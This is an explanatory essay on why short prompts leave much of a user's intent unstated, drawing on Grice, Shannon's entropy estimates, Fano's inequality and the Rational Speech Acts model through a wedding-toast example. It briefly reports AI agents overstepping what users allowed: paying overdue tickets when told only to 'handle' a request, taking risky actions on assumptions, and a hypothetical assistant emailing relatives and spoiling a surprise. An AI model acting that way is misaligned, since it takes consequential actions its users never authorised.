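# The gap between what people write to an AI and what they mean

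## What people write and what they mean

A prompt is the text a person gives an AI model to tell it what they want. Someone who types "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" almost certainly has more in mind than those seven words. The gap is the difference between what a user means and what a reader can recover from the user's words and the available context. It matters in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, because a system can carry out a request as worded and still produce something the user did not want. A common argument is that no short prompt can settle everything its writer intends, so the system must guess the rest and will sometimes guess wrong, and that adding detail narrows the gap.

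The toast is an invented case, so its facts are free to choose. Suppose the writer is the bride's brother. Their father died two years ago, the bride had a first husband, and the groom's family comes from Portugal. None of that appears in the prompt, which leaves at least twelve choices open:

1. Length: one minute or five.
2. Tone: mostly funny or mostly tender.
3. The dead father: mention him or leave him out.
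4. The first marriage: allude to it or keep quiet.
5. The speaker: the brother himself or someone reading on his behalf.
6. The groom: an equal share of the toast or a brief welcome.
7. Childhood stories: real ones, which the brother would have to supply, or none.
8. Teasing: jokes at the bride's expense or no such jokes.
9. Religion: a blessing or secular good wishes.
10. Language: English throughout or a few lines in Portuguese.
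11. Form: a full script or notes to speak from.
12. Ending: a call to raise glasses or some other close.

Two options apiece is a simplification (length alone could take dozens of values), and another family would have another list.

Software cuts the seven words into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. Other text usually accompanies the prompt, such as instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier parts of the conversation, and sometimes stored notes about the user or a document the user has attached. From all of this, a large language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Many current models generate intermediate steps in the same way before they answer. The probabilities come from training, which also gives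 a model its default behavior.

So the father's death can affect the toast only if the text that reaches the model contains some trace of it. The finished toast will still have some length and tone, and it will either mention a father or not. Every open choice that affects the text gets settled, whether or not anyone decided it. "Guessing" is shorthand for the output settling something the user left open, based on patterns from training.

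### The argument in five premises

Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. People mean more than they write.
2. A short text, even with its context, settles only part of what its writer means.
3. The reader must guess the rest.
4. Some of those guesses are wrong.
5. More detail in the text leaves less to guess.

The claim that people mean more than they write needs evidence, even though it looks obvious, because it can be wrong. If users see two toasts that differ on a choice they didn't specify and are happy with either, they had no requirement about that choice, and they left less unsaid than it seemed. Studies in which users reject results for reasons they never wrote down would support the claim.

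Information theory provides units for measuring how much a short text settles. The premise that there is a gap between what people write and what they mean would be doubtful if context and ordinary expectations narrowed the possible meanings so far that a few words could identify the right one.

The claim that the reader must guess is false whenever the reader can ask. A model can reply with a question, leave a blank for the groom's name, or offer three versions. Evidence that questions recover most of what is missing, with little effort from the user, would weaken the claim to "the reader must guess or ask".

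Researchers can measure how often models guess wrong by giving them deliberately incomplete requests and counting the errors, then checking whether the count falls as models improve. If the error rate were near zero, the argument would still be valid but of little interest.

Experiments would support the premise about detail if the same models did better on the same tasks when given more detailed prompts. They would weaken it if longer prompts led models to drop requirements, or if each detail raised as many questions as it settled. For example, "Mention Dad" settles the third item on the list but raises new questions, such as how long to talk about him and whether to do so before or after the jokes. Even when detail leaves the model less to guess, the toast may not be better, because the model still has to write it.

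### Sentence meaning and speaker meaning

Much of the theory of how people mean more than they write comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988). Grice distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he held that speaker meaning depends entirely on what the speaker intends. For example, an oncoming driver who flashes her lights at you at night intends you to believe that your own lights are off. She also intends you to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because you recognise it. On Grice's 1957 account, to mean something is to have layered intentions like these, so the driver can mean something without using a sentence. He later adjusted the account for requests, so that the speaker aims to get the hearer to form an intention to do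 what is asked.

Conversational implicature is Grice's term for what a hearer can work out from the way someone said something, beyond what they said. Grice held that people in conversation normally cooperate. They try to be relevant, truthful and clear, and to give as much information as the purpose of the talk requires and no more. Suppose a motorist says he is low on gas, and a passer-by answers that there is a station around the corner. The answer does not entail that the station is open, but it would be pointless if the station were closed, so the motorist concludes that the passer-by has good reason to think it is open. The passer-by can cancel this implicature without contradiction by adding "but I don't know whether it is open", which would not be possible if it were a logical consequence of the answer.

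The toast prompt also carries implicatures, for example that the brother will give the toast himself. He can cancel that one without contradicting himself by adding that an uncle will read it out. Grice's demand for no more information than necessary also helps explain why prompts are short, since a cooperative writer leaves out whatever he expects the reader to supply. Scholars disagree about how readers supply it. Lepore and Stone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that linguistic rules govern most of what Grice attributed to reasoning about speakers, while Recanati gives such reasoning a larger role than most people recognise. The dispute matters little for prompts, because on either view the hearer understands more than the sentence's literal meaning.

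Silence is harder to interpret. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* points out that John Stuart Mill noticed the basic pattern in 1867. If someone tells you that they saw some of your children, you conclude that they did not see all of them, because otherwise they would most likely have told you. Mill added that this conclusion presupposes that the speaker knew whether those were all the children. Similarly, a reader might reason that if the brother wanted the dead father in the toast, he would have asked for it. That inference is sound only if the brother had considered the question before he typed, because otherwise his silence is not evidence of what he wanted.

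The argument about prompts uses a broader notion of meaning than Grice's. For Grice, speaker meaning consists of intentions that the speaker actually has and wants the hearer to recognise. The brother never formed such intentions about much of what he expects. A joke about the first husband would appal him, but he did not intend anyone to recognise a ban on such jokes, because it never occurred to him that one might appear. The gap as defined above includes unstated requirements like this because users will still judge the result by them. Someone who prefers to keep "meaning" for Grice's narrower notion can accept the rest of the argument and describe this part of the gap as a difference between what users communicate and what they want.

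A reader's ability to fill in what the writer left out depends on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that both share and know they share. Had the brother sent the same seven words to a cousin, she would have known about the father, and he would have known that she knew. A model's training gives it plenty of general information about weddings, but the brother cannot be sure which customs will turn up in the output, and the model has only the text it receives to go on about this family. The linguist Emily Bender (2024) describes communication as a joint activity and observes that people who interpret a written text have no way to confirm or repair their understanding of it. An exchange with a chat model falls somewhere between a conversation and a letter, because misunderstandings can be repaired, but only if one side starts the repair.

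### Four ways for a request to be open

The twelve choices on the list are open in different ways, and these differences determine what it would take to settle them.

A wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings. "My sister's wedding" normally means the wedding at which the sister marries, but if she plans weddings for a living, it could mean one she is organising. In *Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, the computer scientist Terry Winograd (1973) compared "He gave the house plants to charity" with "He gave the boy plants to water". The sentences look alike, but readers use the meanings of the words as well as grammar to group them differently. In practice, ambiguity is often the least troublesome kind of openness; few readers of the brother's prompt, for example, will think "toast" means bread.

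A request is underspecified when the request and its context leave out information that a reader needs in order to act on it. The choice about the father is an example, because no reading of the seven-word prompt includes him. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) makes a similar distinction, treating ambiguity as a property of language itself and underspecification as something that arises between a request and its context. The same request may therefore be underspecified in one setting and complete in another. If the brother had attached a schedule that allots two minutes to each toast, nobody would have to guess the length.

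A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary. A one-minute tribute that ends with a raised glass is a toast and a twenty-minute reminiscence is a speech, but no particular second marks the change. "Toast" has only one reading here, so choosing between readings doesn't help, and more facts about the family would not make the word more precise. A sensible writer stays well inside the clear cases.

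Sometimes the user is indifferent and will accept any outcome. The brother does not care whether the toast begins "Good evening" or "Friends", so no guess about it can be wrong. Indifference is hard to tell apart from underspecification because the prompt doesn't specify the choice in either case, and confusing the two makes it easy to exaggerate the gap. She and colleagues count a request as underspecified when it and its context do not uniquely determine the intended sequence of actions. Taken strictly, that definition would cover nearly every request. A better test is whether the user would reject some of the results that the words and context allow. The answer depends on the person as well as the choice. Most families will not mind whether a toast ends with a call to raise glasses, but a bride who has recently stopped drinking might.

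### Water in the refrigerator

Winograd returned to these problems with Fernando Flores in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which criticized how AI researchers then thought about language. David Chapman retells its best-known example in *purpose of meaning*, a chapter of the online book *Meaningness*. One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and the other says yes. The first looks, sees none and asks where it is. The other replies, "In the cells of the eggplant."

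Richard Ngo, in the essay *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, calls the claim that there is water in the refrigerator "technically true, but pragmatically false". Winograd and Flores fault the answer for not serving its purpose. In a passage quoted on Wikiquote's *Terry Winograd* page, they write that a serious question fits into a background of purposes and understanding, and that an appropriate answer has to be relevant to that background. Their other example is the question of whether pigs can have wings. Someone could answer by discussing genetic engineering, or whether such a creature would still count as a pig, and miss the questioner's reason for asking.

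Chapman argues that the refrigerator example can't be explained by ambiguity, with one sense of "water" for chemists and another for thirsty people, and he varies the scene to show why. In a biochemistry laboratory, where the questioner wants to store a reagent that traces of water would spoil, the answer about the eggplant is a helpful warning. Two people lost in a desert who find an eggplant bush growing in an abandoned refrigerator would be delighted with the same answer, although they want a drink. Someone who says yes and then produces weak lemonade may have answered well or badly, depending on how thirsty the questioner is and what they like. Knowing what the questioner is trying to do is a much better guide to these cases than a list of senses for "water".

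One could try to write the purpose into the question. Abram Demski, in a comment on *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, says the question refers to something like a container of relatively pure water in easily drinkable form. That wording excludes the eggplant, but "relatively" and "easily" are themselves vague, and it is harder to say whether such a paraphrase could ever be complete.

The exchange only partly supports the argument about prompts. It shows that the dictionary meanings of words aren't enough to determine what a request means, but it is little evidence that hearers guess wrong. The reply is absurd because an ordinary adult would not give it seriously. Meaningness points out that people usually hear only one meaning in what others tell them, and that it is usually the right one.

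John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, responded to the book in a note called *Winograd's vagueness* (1986). He was ready to defend the outlook that Winograd and Flores attacked, but he especially liked the refrigerator question and admitted that some of the book's examples caused problems for the formal methods of the day. Winograd had remarked in 1973 that people who talk to each other count on an intelligent hearer to fill in whatever is necessary. In an interview published in 2007, he said that other ways of communicating with a computer could work better than ordinary language because the computer lacked the listener's intelligence.

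Current language models have much of what Winograd found missing, and general knowledge of what thirsty people want is enough to handle the refrigerator example. The example of the dead father is different because the prompt doesn't mention that he died. More capable models may guess better at what a grieving family would like, but they can't learn of his death through intelligence alone.

### Goals in ordinary language

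Alignment researchers have mostly been concerned with goals, where a wrong guess can do more harm than it does in everyday conversation. *Aligning Massive Models* (Steinhardt, 2023) uses "intent alignment", a term Steinhardt believes Paul Christiano coined, for the part of the field that tries to make a system conform to its designer's intended goals. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024), a long survey of open problems, makes the argument about prompts briefly in a section headed "Natural Language Underspecifies Goals".

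That section deals with agents, which are language models with tools that let them act as well as write. An agent typically receives its goal and information about its surroundings as text in the prompt. Anwar and colleagues grant that ordinary language is a richer and more natural way to state a goal than a hand-built objective function (a formula that scores outcomes, whose score the system tries to maximise), but they maintain that it still underspecifies goals. Users make this worse by not spelling out what they want, especially which parts of the environment the agent should leave unchanged.

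Anwar and colleagues connect this omission with the frame problem, a classic difficulty in AI that began with the attempt to state in logic everything an action does not change. People seldom list what a helper should leave alone, because the list would be endless and a human helper knows most of it. Suppose the brother's assistant has access to his email. It might ask a dozen relatives for childhood stories and write an excellent toast from their replies, but let the bride find out about a surprise he had planned. That would be a negative side effect, the survey's term for when an agent succeeds at its task but changes its environment in ways nobody wanted.

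The survey by Anwar and colleagues cites experiments by Ruan and colleagues (2023), which found that agents of that time made unwarranted assumptions when instructions were incomplete, and took risky actions as a result. The survey adds no measurements of its own, and models have changed a great deal since 2023, but the concern remains. In an example from She and colleagues, a user tells an agent only to "handle" a request. The user might have wanted the agent to pay, refuse, pass on the news or ask for confirmation, but the agent goes ahead and pays some overdue tickets.

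In another example, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel the money instead. In both cases the agent fails to do what the user meant, but only the "handle" case comes from a gap between what the user wrote and what they meant. The request for $30 was clear about everything important, and it is hard to see what more the user should have written. Mistakes like this one should therefore not be counted as evidence that agents' guesses go wrong.

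Several of the remedies that Anwar and colleagues discuss come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. An agent could ask when it is uncertain, act conservatively to avoid disturbing much, or use other evidence of what people want, such as demonstrations or the state in which people have left their surroundings. None of these requires the user to write a longer prompt. Anwar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how well these remedies would work for language-model agents in unfamiliar situations. One obstacle is that models would have to get better at "knowing what they don't know". An assistant will ask before it emails the relatives only if it can detect that the brother's permission is in doubt.

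## How much a short prompt can settle

Information theory measures in bits how much a message settles. One bit settles a choice between two options that the reader considers equally likely, such as whether to mention the dead father. Two such choices have four possible combinations and take 2 bits. The twelve choices on the brother's list have 2¹², or 4,096, combinations, so if all were equally likely, a reader would need 12 bits to identify the kind of toast he wants.

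In practice some combinations are much likelier than others. Most people who ask for a toast in English want it in English, and hardly anyone wants an allusion to a previous husband. Entropy takes such expectations into account. It is the average number of bits it takes to settle what is still uncertain, and for possible meanings m with probabilities P(m) the formula is

H = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m)

Suppose the reader has a best guess for each of the twelve questions, and each guess has a 0.9 probability of being right. Learning that a guess was right gives the reader only 0.15 bits, because they expected it, while learning that it was wrong gives 3.32 bits but happens one time in ten. The average is 0.47 bits per question, or about 5.6 bits for all twelve. This total assumes that the answers are independent, but a brother who wants a funny toast probably wants some teasing too, and links like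 that lower the total further.

Good expectations therefore remove more than half of the uncertainty before the brother has written anything about his family. But a reader who picked the favourite for all twelve choices would get every one right only 28% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself twelve times), and would get 1.2 wrong on average.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty (entropy) about another. Suppose the reader thinks the brother is equally likely to want his father mentioned or left out. If the brother always writes "Mention Dad" or "Leave Dad out" according to what he wants, his words and his wish share 1 bit of mutual information. The seven-word prompt shares none with that wish if brothers who want their father mentioned are just as likely to type it as brothers who don't.

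### Pixels and choices

A prompt looks far too short to specify what it asks for. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) calculate the length needed to specify a small image in *Position*, a paper arguing that ordinary language should not fully replace programming languages and other formal languages. A colour image of 250 by 250 pixels has 62,500 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue level. Each level has 256 possible values and so takes 8 bits, which makes 1.5 million bits for the whole image. A character from an alphabet of 32 carries at most 5 bits, so picking out one image from all possible images would take at least 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel.

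One novel is too low an estimate for ordinary English, which carries closer to 1 bit per character than 5, so the description would have to be five novels long. But 1.5 million bits is far more than almost any real request needs. Nearly all possible images are coloured static, which nobody asks for. Wagner and colleagues concede that the images people want are a much smaller set, though they don't estimate how much smaller. Someone who asks for a dog on some grass will also accept many different pictures. The full 1.5 million bits are needed only when a user wants one exact arrangement of pixels and has no reason to expect any arrangement more than another.

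In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) argues that a fiction writer makes a choice about almost every word. A ten-thousand-word story therefore takes about ten thousand choices, while someone who types a hundred-word prompt has made about a hundred. The program has to fill in the rest. It can average the choices other writers have made, which Chiang thinks is why so much generated text is bland, or it can imitate one particular writer, which makes the story derivative.

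Chiang himself says that one choice per word is an oversimplification. Adding "Portuguese" to the toast prompt might change fifty words of the story, while many of the words in any story follow almost automatically from the ones before. A reply in the literary newsletter The Common Reader objects that a model can make very different choices depending on the prompt, and that users can prompt it repeatedly. Chiang's essay had already described the film director Bennett Miller doing this. Miller wrote detailed prompts for the image generator DALL-E 2, told it to revise the results again and again, and went through more than a hundred thousand images to arrive at the twenty in his exhibition. Chiang thinks someone who controlled an image through tens of thousands of words of prompts would be an artist. But he doubts that companies want to sell a tool that requires so much work, since the attraction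 of these programs is that they produce far more than the user puts in.

Chiang is writing about art and who deserves credit for it, so he counts every choice, including those the user had no opinion on. But choices of that kind are not part of the gap between what the user wrote and what they meant. Someone who asks for a story without having particular sentences in mind has not failed to communicate ten thousand choices. Chiang also grants that people don't expect most writing, such as reports and emails, to embody thousands of choices. A wedding toast falls somewhere between an email and a short story.

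### What twenty words can carry

Counting can also make a prompt's capacity look enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 100,000²⁰ strings of twenty words, or about 2³³², so a twenty-word prompt has a capacity of about 332 bits. The brother's list requires at most 12. Even one word, with a capacity of 16.6 bits, would be enough to order the right toast if the brother and the model shared a catalogue that assigned a different word to each of the 4,096 kinds.

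Most strings of twenty words are gibberish that people don't write. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated how much this matters by measuring how well people can predict English. He asked a subject to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and supplied the correct letter after each mistake. In one passage the subject guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly. In another version the subject kept guessing until each character was right, and 79 of 102 characters took only one guess.

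Shannon used results like these to calculate upper and lower bounds on the entropy of English. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent, each character would carry 4.76 bits. He estimated that a character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, or roughly one, for a reader who has already seen about 100 characters of the text. About three quarters of written English is redundant in the sense that a reader who knows the language could have predicted it.

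Twenty English words with their spaces come to about 110 characters, which carry roughly 65 to 145 bits by Shannon's bounds. The start of a prompt is harder to predict than the middle of a book, so the figure for a prompt would be a little higher. Even though redundancy removes more than half of the theoretical capacity, twenty words still carry several times as many bits as the brother needs.

The brother's seven words carry plenty of information, but almost none of it indicates which of the 4,096 kinds of toast he wants. Shannon estimated, from word frequencies alone, an average of 11.82 bits per word. Seven words would then carry about 83 bits, or fewer once we account for how much each word helps predict the next. Those bits go towards distinguishing a toast for a sister's wedding from everything else people ask a model to write, such as leases, recipes and computer programs.

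He could easily fix that for the choices on the list. "Two minutes, mostly funny, mention Dad, nothing about the first marriage" settles four of them in eleven words, and at that rate he could cover all twelve in 33. He would first have to think of them, though, and then bother to type them. He would also need finer distinctions than the list allows, since there are many ways to be mostly funny. Still, 33 words is a short prompt by most people's standards, and nothing in this arithmetic shows that it would be too short.

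### Why people leave so much out

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that any efficient way of communicating will look ambiguous out of context. An informative context reduces, on average, the listener's uncertainty about the meaning. An efficient speaker gives only enough information to resolve the uncertainty that remains, because anything more repeats what the listener can already tell. Someone who meets the same words without the context therefore has too little information to recover the meaning. For example, "run" can mean a jog, a score in baseball or a tear in a stocking, but a speaker at a baseball game doesn't need a longer word to refer to a score.

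This part of the argument doesn't depend on what the meanings or contexts are, so it applies to a word with several senses as well as to a request that leaves out the length of the toast.

If two meanings rarely occur in the same contexts, speakers can save effort by using the easier of two words for both. Piantadosi and colleagues tested this on word lists in English, German and Dutch, and found that short and frequent word forms tend to have more meanings. Forms with more predictable sequences of sounds also had more meanings in German and Dutch, but this was not true of English words that sound alike. People sometimes put in more effort to be clearer. Pilots say "Bravo" for the letter B because the longer name is easier to make out over a bad radio connection, and a long prompt similarly takes more effort to write but makes the meaning clearer.

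In their paper, Piantadosi and colleagues argue against Noam Chomsky, who had cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication. The linguist Peter Svenonius, in *Language is only used for communication*, replies that they have missed Chomsky's point, which is about language as a biological capacity for structured symbolic computation. The two sides disagree about why human languages are the way they are, but either way, context lowers the number of bits a speaker has to send.

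Piantadosi and colleagues explicitly assume that the speaker and listener have the same or nearly the same coding scheme, which means similar expectations about language and the world, and that they are equally able to use the context. This assumption causes trouble when applied to prompts. They quote the linguist Stephen Levinson's summary of human conversation, "inference is cheap, articulation expensive", but relying on inference saves effort only if the listener usually infers what the speaker had in mind.

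In Shannon's guessing experiment, a subject guessed the letters of a passage, and Shannon wrote it out again with a dash for each correct guess and the actual letter for each miss. The shortened version contains as much information as the original, but restoring the text requires an "identical twin" of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same places. Anyone else would fill some of the dashes with different letters. The brother likewise left out of his prompt what he thought any sensible reader would supply, and nobody has checked whether the model's guesses match his.

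When a model's expectations don't match what a user wants, specifying the user's choices can take more bits than if the model had no expectations. Suppose the model gives its top answers a probability of 0.9, but in families like this one they are right only seven times in ten. A shorthand based on the model's expectations would then need an average of 1.1 bits per choice (0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 3.32), or 13.2 bits for twelve choices, while a reader with no expectations would need 12. Without a shorthand, the mismatch leads the model to make confident mistakes.

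Prompt templates are one attempt at an agreed code. Peng (2026), in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, tests a form with eight headings: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. Each heading reminds the user of a choice and shows the model which question an answer belongs to. Under "how much", for example, "two minutes" can only be a length. The main experiment compared 3,240 outputs from several kinds of prompt, including two rival templates. Another AI model used the original task description to score how well each output fitted the user's likely intent. The scores did not draw on any actual user's wishes, so they cannot show whether the form conveyed what a particular user had in mind.

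The brother can send less if he would accept any of several results, and this requires no agreement about expectations. Wagner and colleagues define a task's specificity as the smallest mutual information between the result a user envisions and the result the system produces for which the system's result is almost certain to be acceptable. Specificity is zero if the user will accept anything, and equals the full entropy of the envisioned result if only that exact result will do. When all results are equally likely, specificity is the logarithm of the ratio of possible results to acceptable ones.

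If the brother would accept either option on seven of his twelve choices, then 128 of the 4,096 kinds of toast would satisfy him. The specificity is log₂(4,096/128), or 5 bits. If the reader can also guess each of the remaining five choices correctly nine times in ten, about 2.3 bits of uncertainty remain. However, one should be careful about assuming in advance that users are indifferent. Wagner and colleagues describe users with latent preferences, who believe they have no view about something until they see a result and discover that they do. The brother may think he doesn't mind how the toast ends and then dislike the ending he gets.

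### What later processing cannot add

From the moment the brother sends his prompt, the data processing inequality limits what anyone can do with it. Let X be what he wants, Y all the text that reaches the model, and Z the finished toast. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

where I stands for mutual information. The toast can't contain more information about the brother's wishes than the text did, however large the model is and however long it works. Wagner and colleagues apply the inequality to the whole path from the result a user envisions, through the set of results they would accept and the words they choose, to the output. Information about the envisioned result can be lost at each stage, but no stage can restore it.

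If a thousand brothers send the same seven words and half of them want their father mentioned, the model receives nothing that distinguishes the two halves. Whatever policy it follows, its toasts will be right about the father for about five hundred brothers. If nine hundred wanted him mentioned, a model that always mentioned him would be right nine hundred times, still without any information about the individual brother. The inequality limits how closely an output can follow a particular user's wishes. Training can improve how often a default suits users in general, because that depends on what the model has learned about people.

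Y includes the prompt, stored notes and anything the model looks up. When an assistant seems to read a user's mind, the information usually came from one of these sources, or the user wanted what most people want.

In one version of the study, the user writes a single sentence and an AI system fills in the other seven headings of Peng's template. The expanded prompt is longer and looks more definite, but by the data processing inequality it contains no more information about the user's wishes than the sentence did. It does make the system's guesses visible, and the user adds new information by correcting them. In a separate part of the study, with 50 users doing tasks of their own, 82% needed to adjust at most two of the eight headings. That suggests the guesses were reasonable, though it may also mean that some users weren't particular.

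### A lower bound on error

A shortage of information does not by itself tell anyone how much harm it will do. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, prove a theorem that connects the two. They consider users who each have one task from a large range in mind, and they ask how small the average loss could possibly be, given how much the system can learn about the task from the prompt. The theorem's main result is

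R ≥ αδ[1 − (B + log 2)/log K]₊

The symbols have the following meanings.

- **K** is the number of tasks in some finite set, within which every task is equally likely.
- **α** is the probability that a user's task belongs to this set.
- **R**, the user's risk, is the average loss over all users. The loss compares the probabilities that the user would ideally want the system to give to different outputs with the probabilities it actually gives. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree.
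- **δ** is a minimum distance between the tasks. For any two tasks in the set, no single way of responding brings the average of the two losses below δ.
- **B** is an upper limit on the mutual information between the user's task and whatever the system works from once it has read the prompt and any rewriting has taken place.
- **log K** is the information it takes to identify one of the K tasks, and **log 2** is one bit.
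- **[ ]₊** means that a negative value inside the brackets counts as zero.

The proof first relates the user's loss to the probability of guessing their task wrong. Suppose an onlooker sees the system's response and guesses the task it suits best. If the true task is i and the onlooker guesses j, the response must fit j at least as well as it fits i, so the loss on i is at least the average of the two losses. By the definition of δ, that average is at least δ, so the user loses at least δ whenever the onlooker is wrong. If P is the probability that the onlooker guesses wrong, the average loss on these K tasks is at least δP. The loss for users whose tasks lie outside the set can't be negative, so the risk over all users is at least αδP.

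It remains to show that P can't be too small, and for this Mguni and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a classic result about guessing from incomplete information. Before the prompt arrives, the uncertainty about the task is log K. The prompt removes at most B, which leaves at least log K − B. Now imagine telling the onlooker the answer in stages. Whether the guess was right takes at most one bit. If it was wrong, naming the right task takes at most log K bits more, and this happens with probability P. Together these must cover the remaining uncertainty, so

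log K − B ≤ log 2 + P log K

Rearranging gives P ≥ 1 − (B + log 2)/log K, and multiplying by αδ gives the theorem. The data processing inequality also implies that when software rewrites or summarises a prompt before the model acts on it, the new version contains no more information than the original.

If K = 1,024, identifying the task takes 10 bits. If at most B = 6 bits get through, the onlooker must be wrong at least 1 − 7/10 = 30% of the time, so the risk is at least 0.3αδ. A larger model or more data cannot bring the risk below that. With B = 9, the lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 10/10 = 0, so the lower bound on the risk is also zero.

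Nine bits aren't enough to identify one of 1,024 tasks without error, even though the formula's floor disappears at that point. The formula simplifies Fano's inequality by allowing a full bit for whether the guess was right, but that information amounts to much less than a bit when wrong guesses are rare. The more exact form, which Mguni and colleagues also state, implies that an onlooker with 9 bits would still be wrong at least 6% of the time. Between 9 and 10 bits, some errors remain unavoidable, but the simplified formula gives no minimum rate for them.

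Mguni and colleagues prove a companion theorem about a system that has identified the task but may not respond as the user wishes, for example because of a safety rule. The user can be worse off in this case too, but not because of a gap between their words and their meaning.

### A pain scale with ten points

In the paper's clearest example, a patient can report pain only as a whole number from 1 to 10. The true severity, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each number covers a range one tenth wide, so patients at 0.61 and 0.69 both report 7. The appropriate treatment differs slightly between them, but a system that has only the number must treat them alike.

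In the example, the ideal prediction for a patient is a bell curve centred at θ with variance σ², which represents biological variation that nobody could predict. If the system centres its curve at μ, its loss is (θ − μ)²/(2σ²). Severity varies evenly across a range of width 0.1, so the system does best by putting μ in the middle of that range, which gives an average squared error of 0.1²/12, or 1/1,200. Dividing by 2σ² gives an average loss of 1/(2,400σ²), and no amount of data about other patients will reduce it.

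Mguni and colleagues stress that this floor is greater than zero, but it may be very small. The typical error is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.1, the loss is about 0.04 nats, or 0.06 bits. A 100-point scale would make the loss a hundred times smaller. The limit exists only because the example restricts patients to ten answers. A patient who can type freely may say that the pain is worse than last week and stops her sleeping, which could be more useful than another decimal place. Mguni and colleagues suggest that photographs or other evidence could supply information that the number leaves out.

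### When wrong guesses are inevitable

The theorem is sound, but it applies to real prompts only when the tasks differ enough that no single response serves two of them well. This condition can fail when people are indifferent. Two brothers who disagree only about how the toast should open, and don't feel strongly about it, can both be happy with the same text. Grouping together all the wishes that a single toast would satisfy restores the condition, but it also makes K smaller, so the prompt has less to settle.

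The tasks must also be equally likely, and the toast example shows how much this matters. Suppose the prompt says nothing about any of the twelve choices. If all 4,096 combinations are equally likely and only one is acceptable, a guess is wrong 99.98% of the time. If the reader's best guess for each choice has a 0.9 probability of being right, the failure rate for the same prompt drops to 72%. If the brother also cares about only five of the twelve choices, it drops to 41%.

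B is the hardest quantity to determine. Mguni and colleagues point out that it measures information about the task, not the length of the prompt. A thousand words that would fit any wedding may add none, while "Dad died two years ago" adds a good deal. They show that B must be finite if users need some effort to depart from their habitual ways of writing prompts, which is plausible, but this result doesn't give the value of B. Nobody has measured B for real prompts. Doing so would require a record of what many users wanted, made separately from what they typed, and a way to tell which differences they cared about.

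For any finite B, a large enough K produces a positive floor. If B were 100 bits, more than 2¹⁰¹ well-separated and equally likely tasks would be enough. Mguni and colleagues therefore conclude that there are families of tasks on which any system with limited capacity must sometimes fail. The result doesn't show whether people's ordinary requests contain such a family or how often a request would fall within it, and the floor is tiny if α is tiny.

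"Inevitably" is therefore justified when a system has to act on a single message, several responses are about equally likely to be what the user wants, no single response would serve all the likely meanings, and nothing in the message or its context shows which one the user intends. The father's place in the toast may well be such a case. If the model asked a question, the user's reply would count as further text and raise B, as would three more words in the prompt.

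## How language models fill in what a prompt leaves out

If the brother sends only his seven words and the model asks nothing, the model still makes all twelve choices when it writes the toast. Bayes' rule describes how a sensible reader would make them. The reader starts with a prior, the probability of each possible meaning before seeing the words, and multiplies each probability by the chance that someone with that meaning would have chosen those words. The reader then scales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior, the probability of each meaning after reading the words.

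In 2012, the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman put Grice's account of conversation into mathematical form, known as the Rational Speech Acts model. In this model, the listener infers what a speaker means by considering why someone who hoped to be understood would have chosen those words over others.

### What "short" tells the reader

Suppose the brother adds the word "short" to his request for a toast. Among people in his position, 70% want a one-minute toast and 30% want a three-minute one. Those who want one minute write "short" 90% of the time, and those who want three write it 30% of the time.

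Out of 1,000 such people, 700 want one minute and 630 of them write "short". Another 300 want three minutes, and 90 of them write "short". So 630 of the 720 people who used the word want one minute:

P(one minute | "short") = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.63 / 0.72 = 0.875

The word raised the probability from 0.7 to 0.875, so the reader had most of that confidence before reading it. In a family that usually gives long toasts, the prior for one minute might be only 0.3, and the same word would raise it to 0.56. Two readers can therefore reason correctly from the same message and write toasts of different lengths.

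The 90% and 30% were simply given here. The Rational Speech Acts model derives such figures from what the words literally mean, in three steps:

- Literal listener: L₀(m | u) ∝ P(m) if the words u are true of the meaning m, and 0 otherwise
- Speaker: S(u | m) ∝ exp(α[log L₀(m | u) − c(u)])
- Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | u) ∝ P(m) × S(u | m)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", c(u) is the effort of saying u, and α is how reliably the speaker picks the most effective words.

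Suppose the speaker can say "short", which is true of both lengths, or "three-minute", which is true of only one. For simplicity, α is 1 and effort is ignored. A literal listener who hears "short" still gives one minute a probability of 0.7 and three minutes 0.3, while one who hears "three-minute" is certain of three. A speaker who wants three minutes therefore gives "short" a weight of 0.3 and "three-minute" a weight of 1, and says "short" 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of the time. A speaker who wants one minute always says "short". A pragmatic listener who hears "short" is therefore 91% confident of one minute, because a speaker who wanted three would usually have said "three-minute". Mill's remark about seeing some of your children works the same way.

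Readers can conclude less from what a prompt leaves out when people take less care in writing it. For example, if the effort of typing "three-minute" halves the weight of that option, 37.5% of the people who want three minutes write "short" instead, and the listener's confidence falls to 86%.

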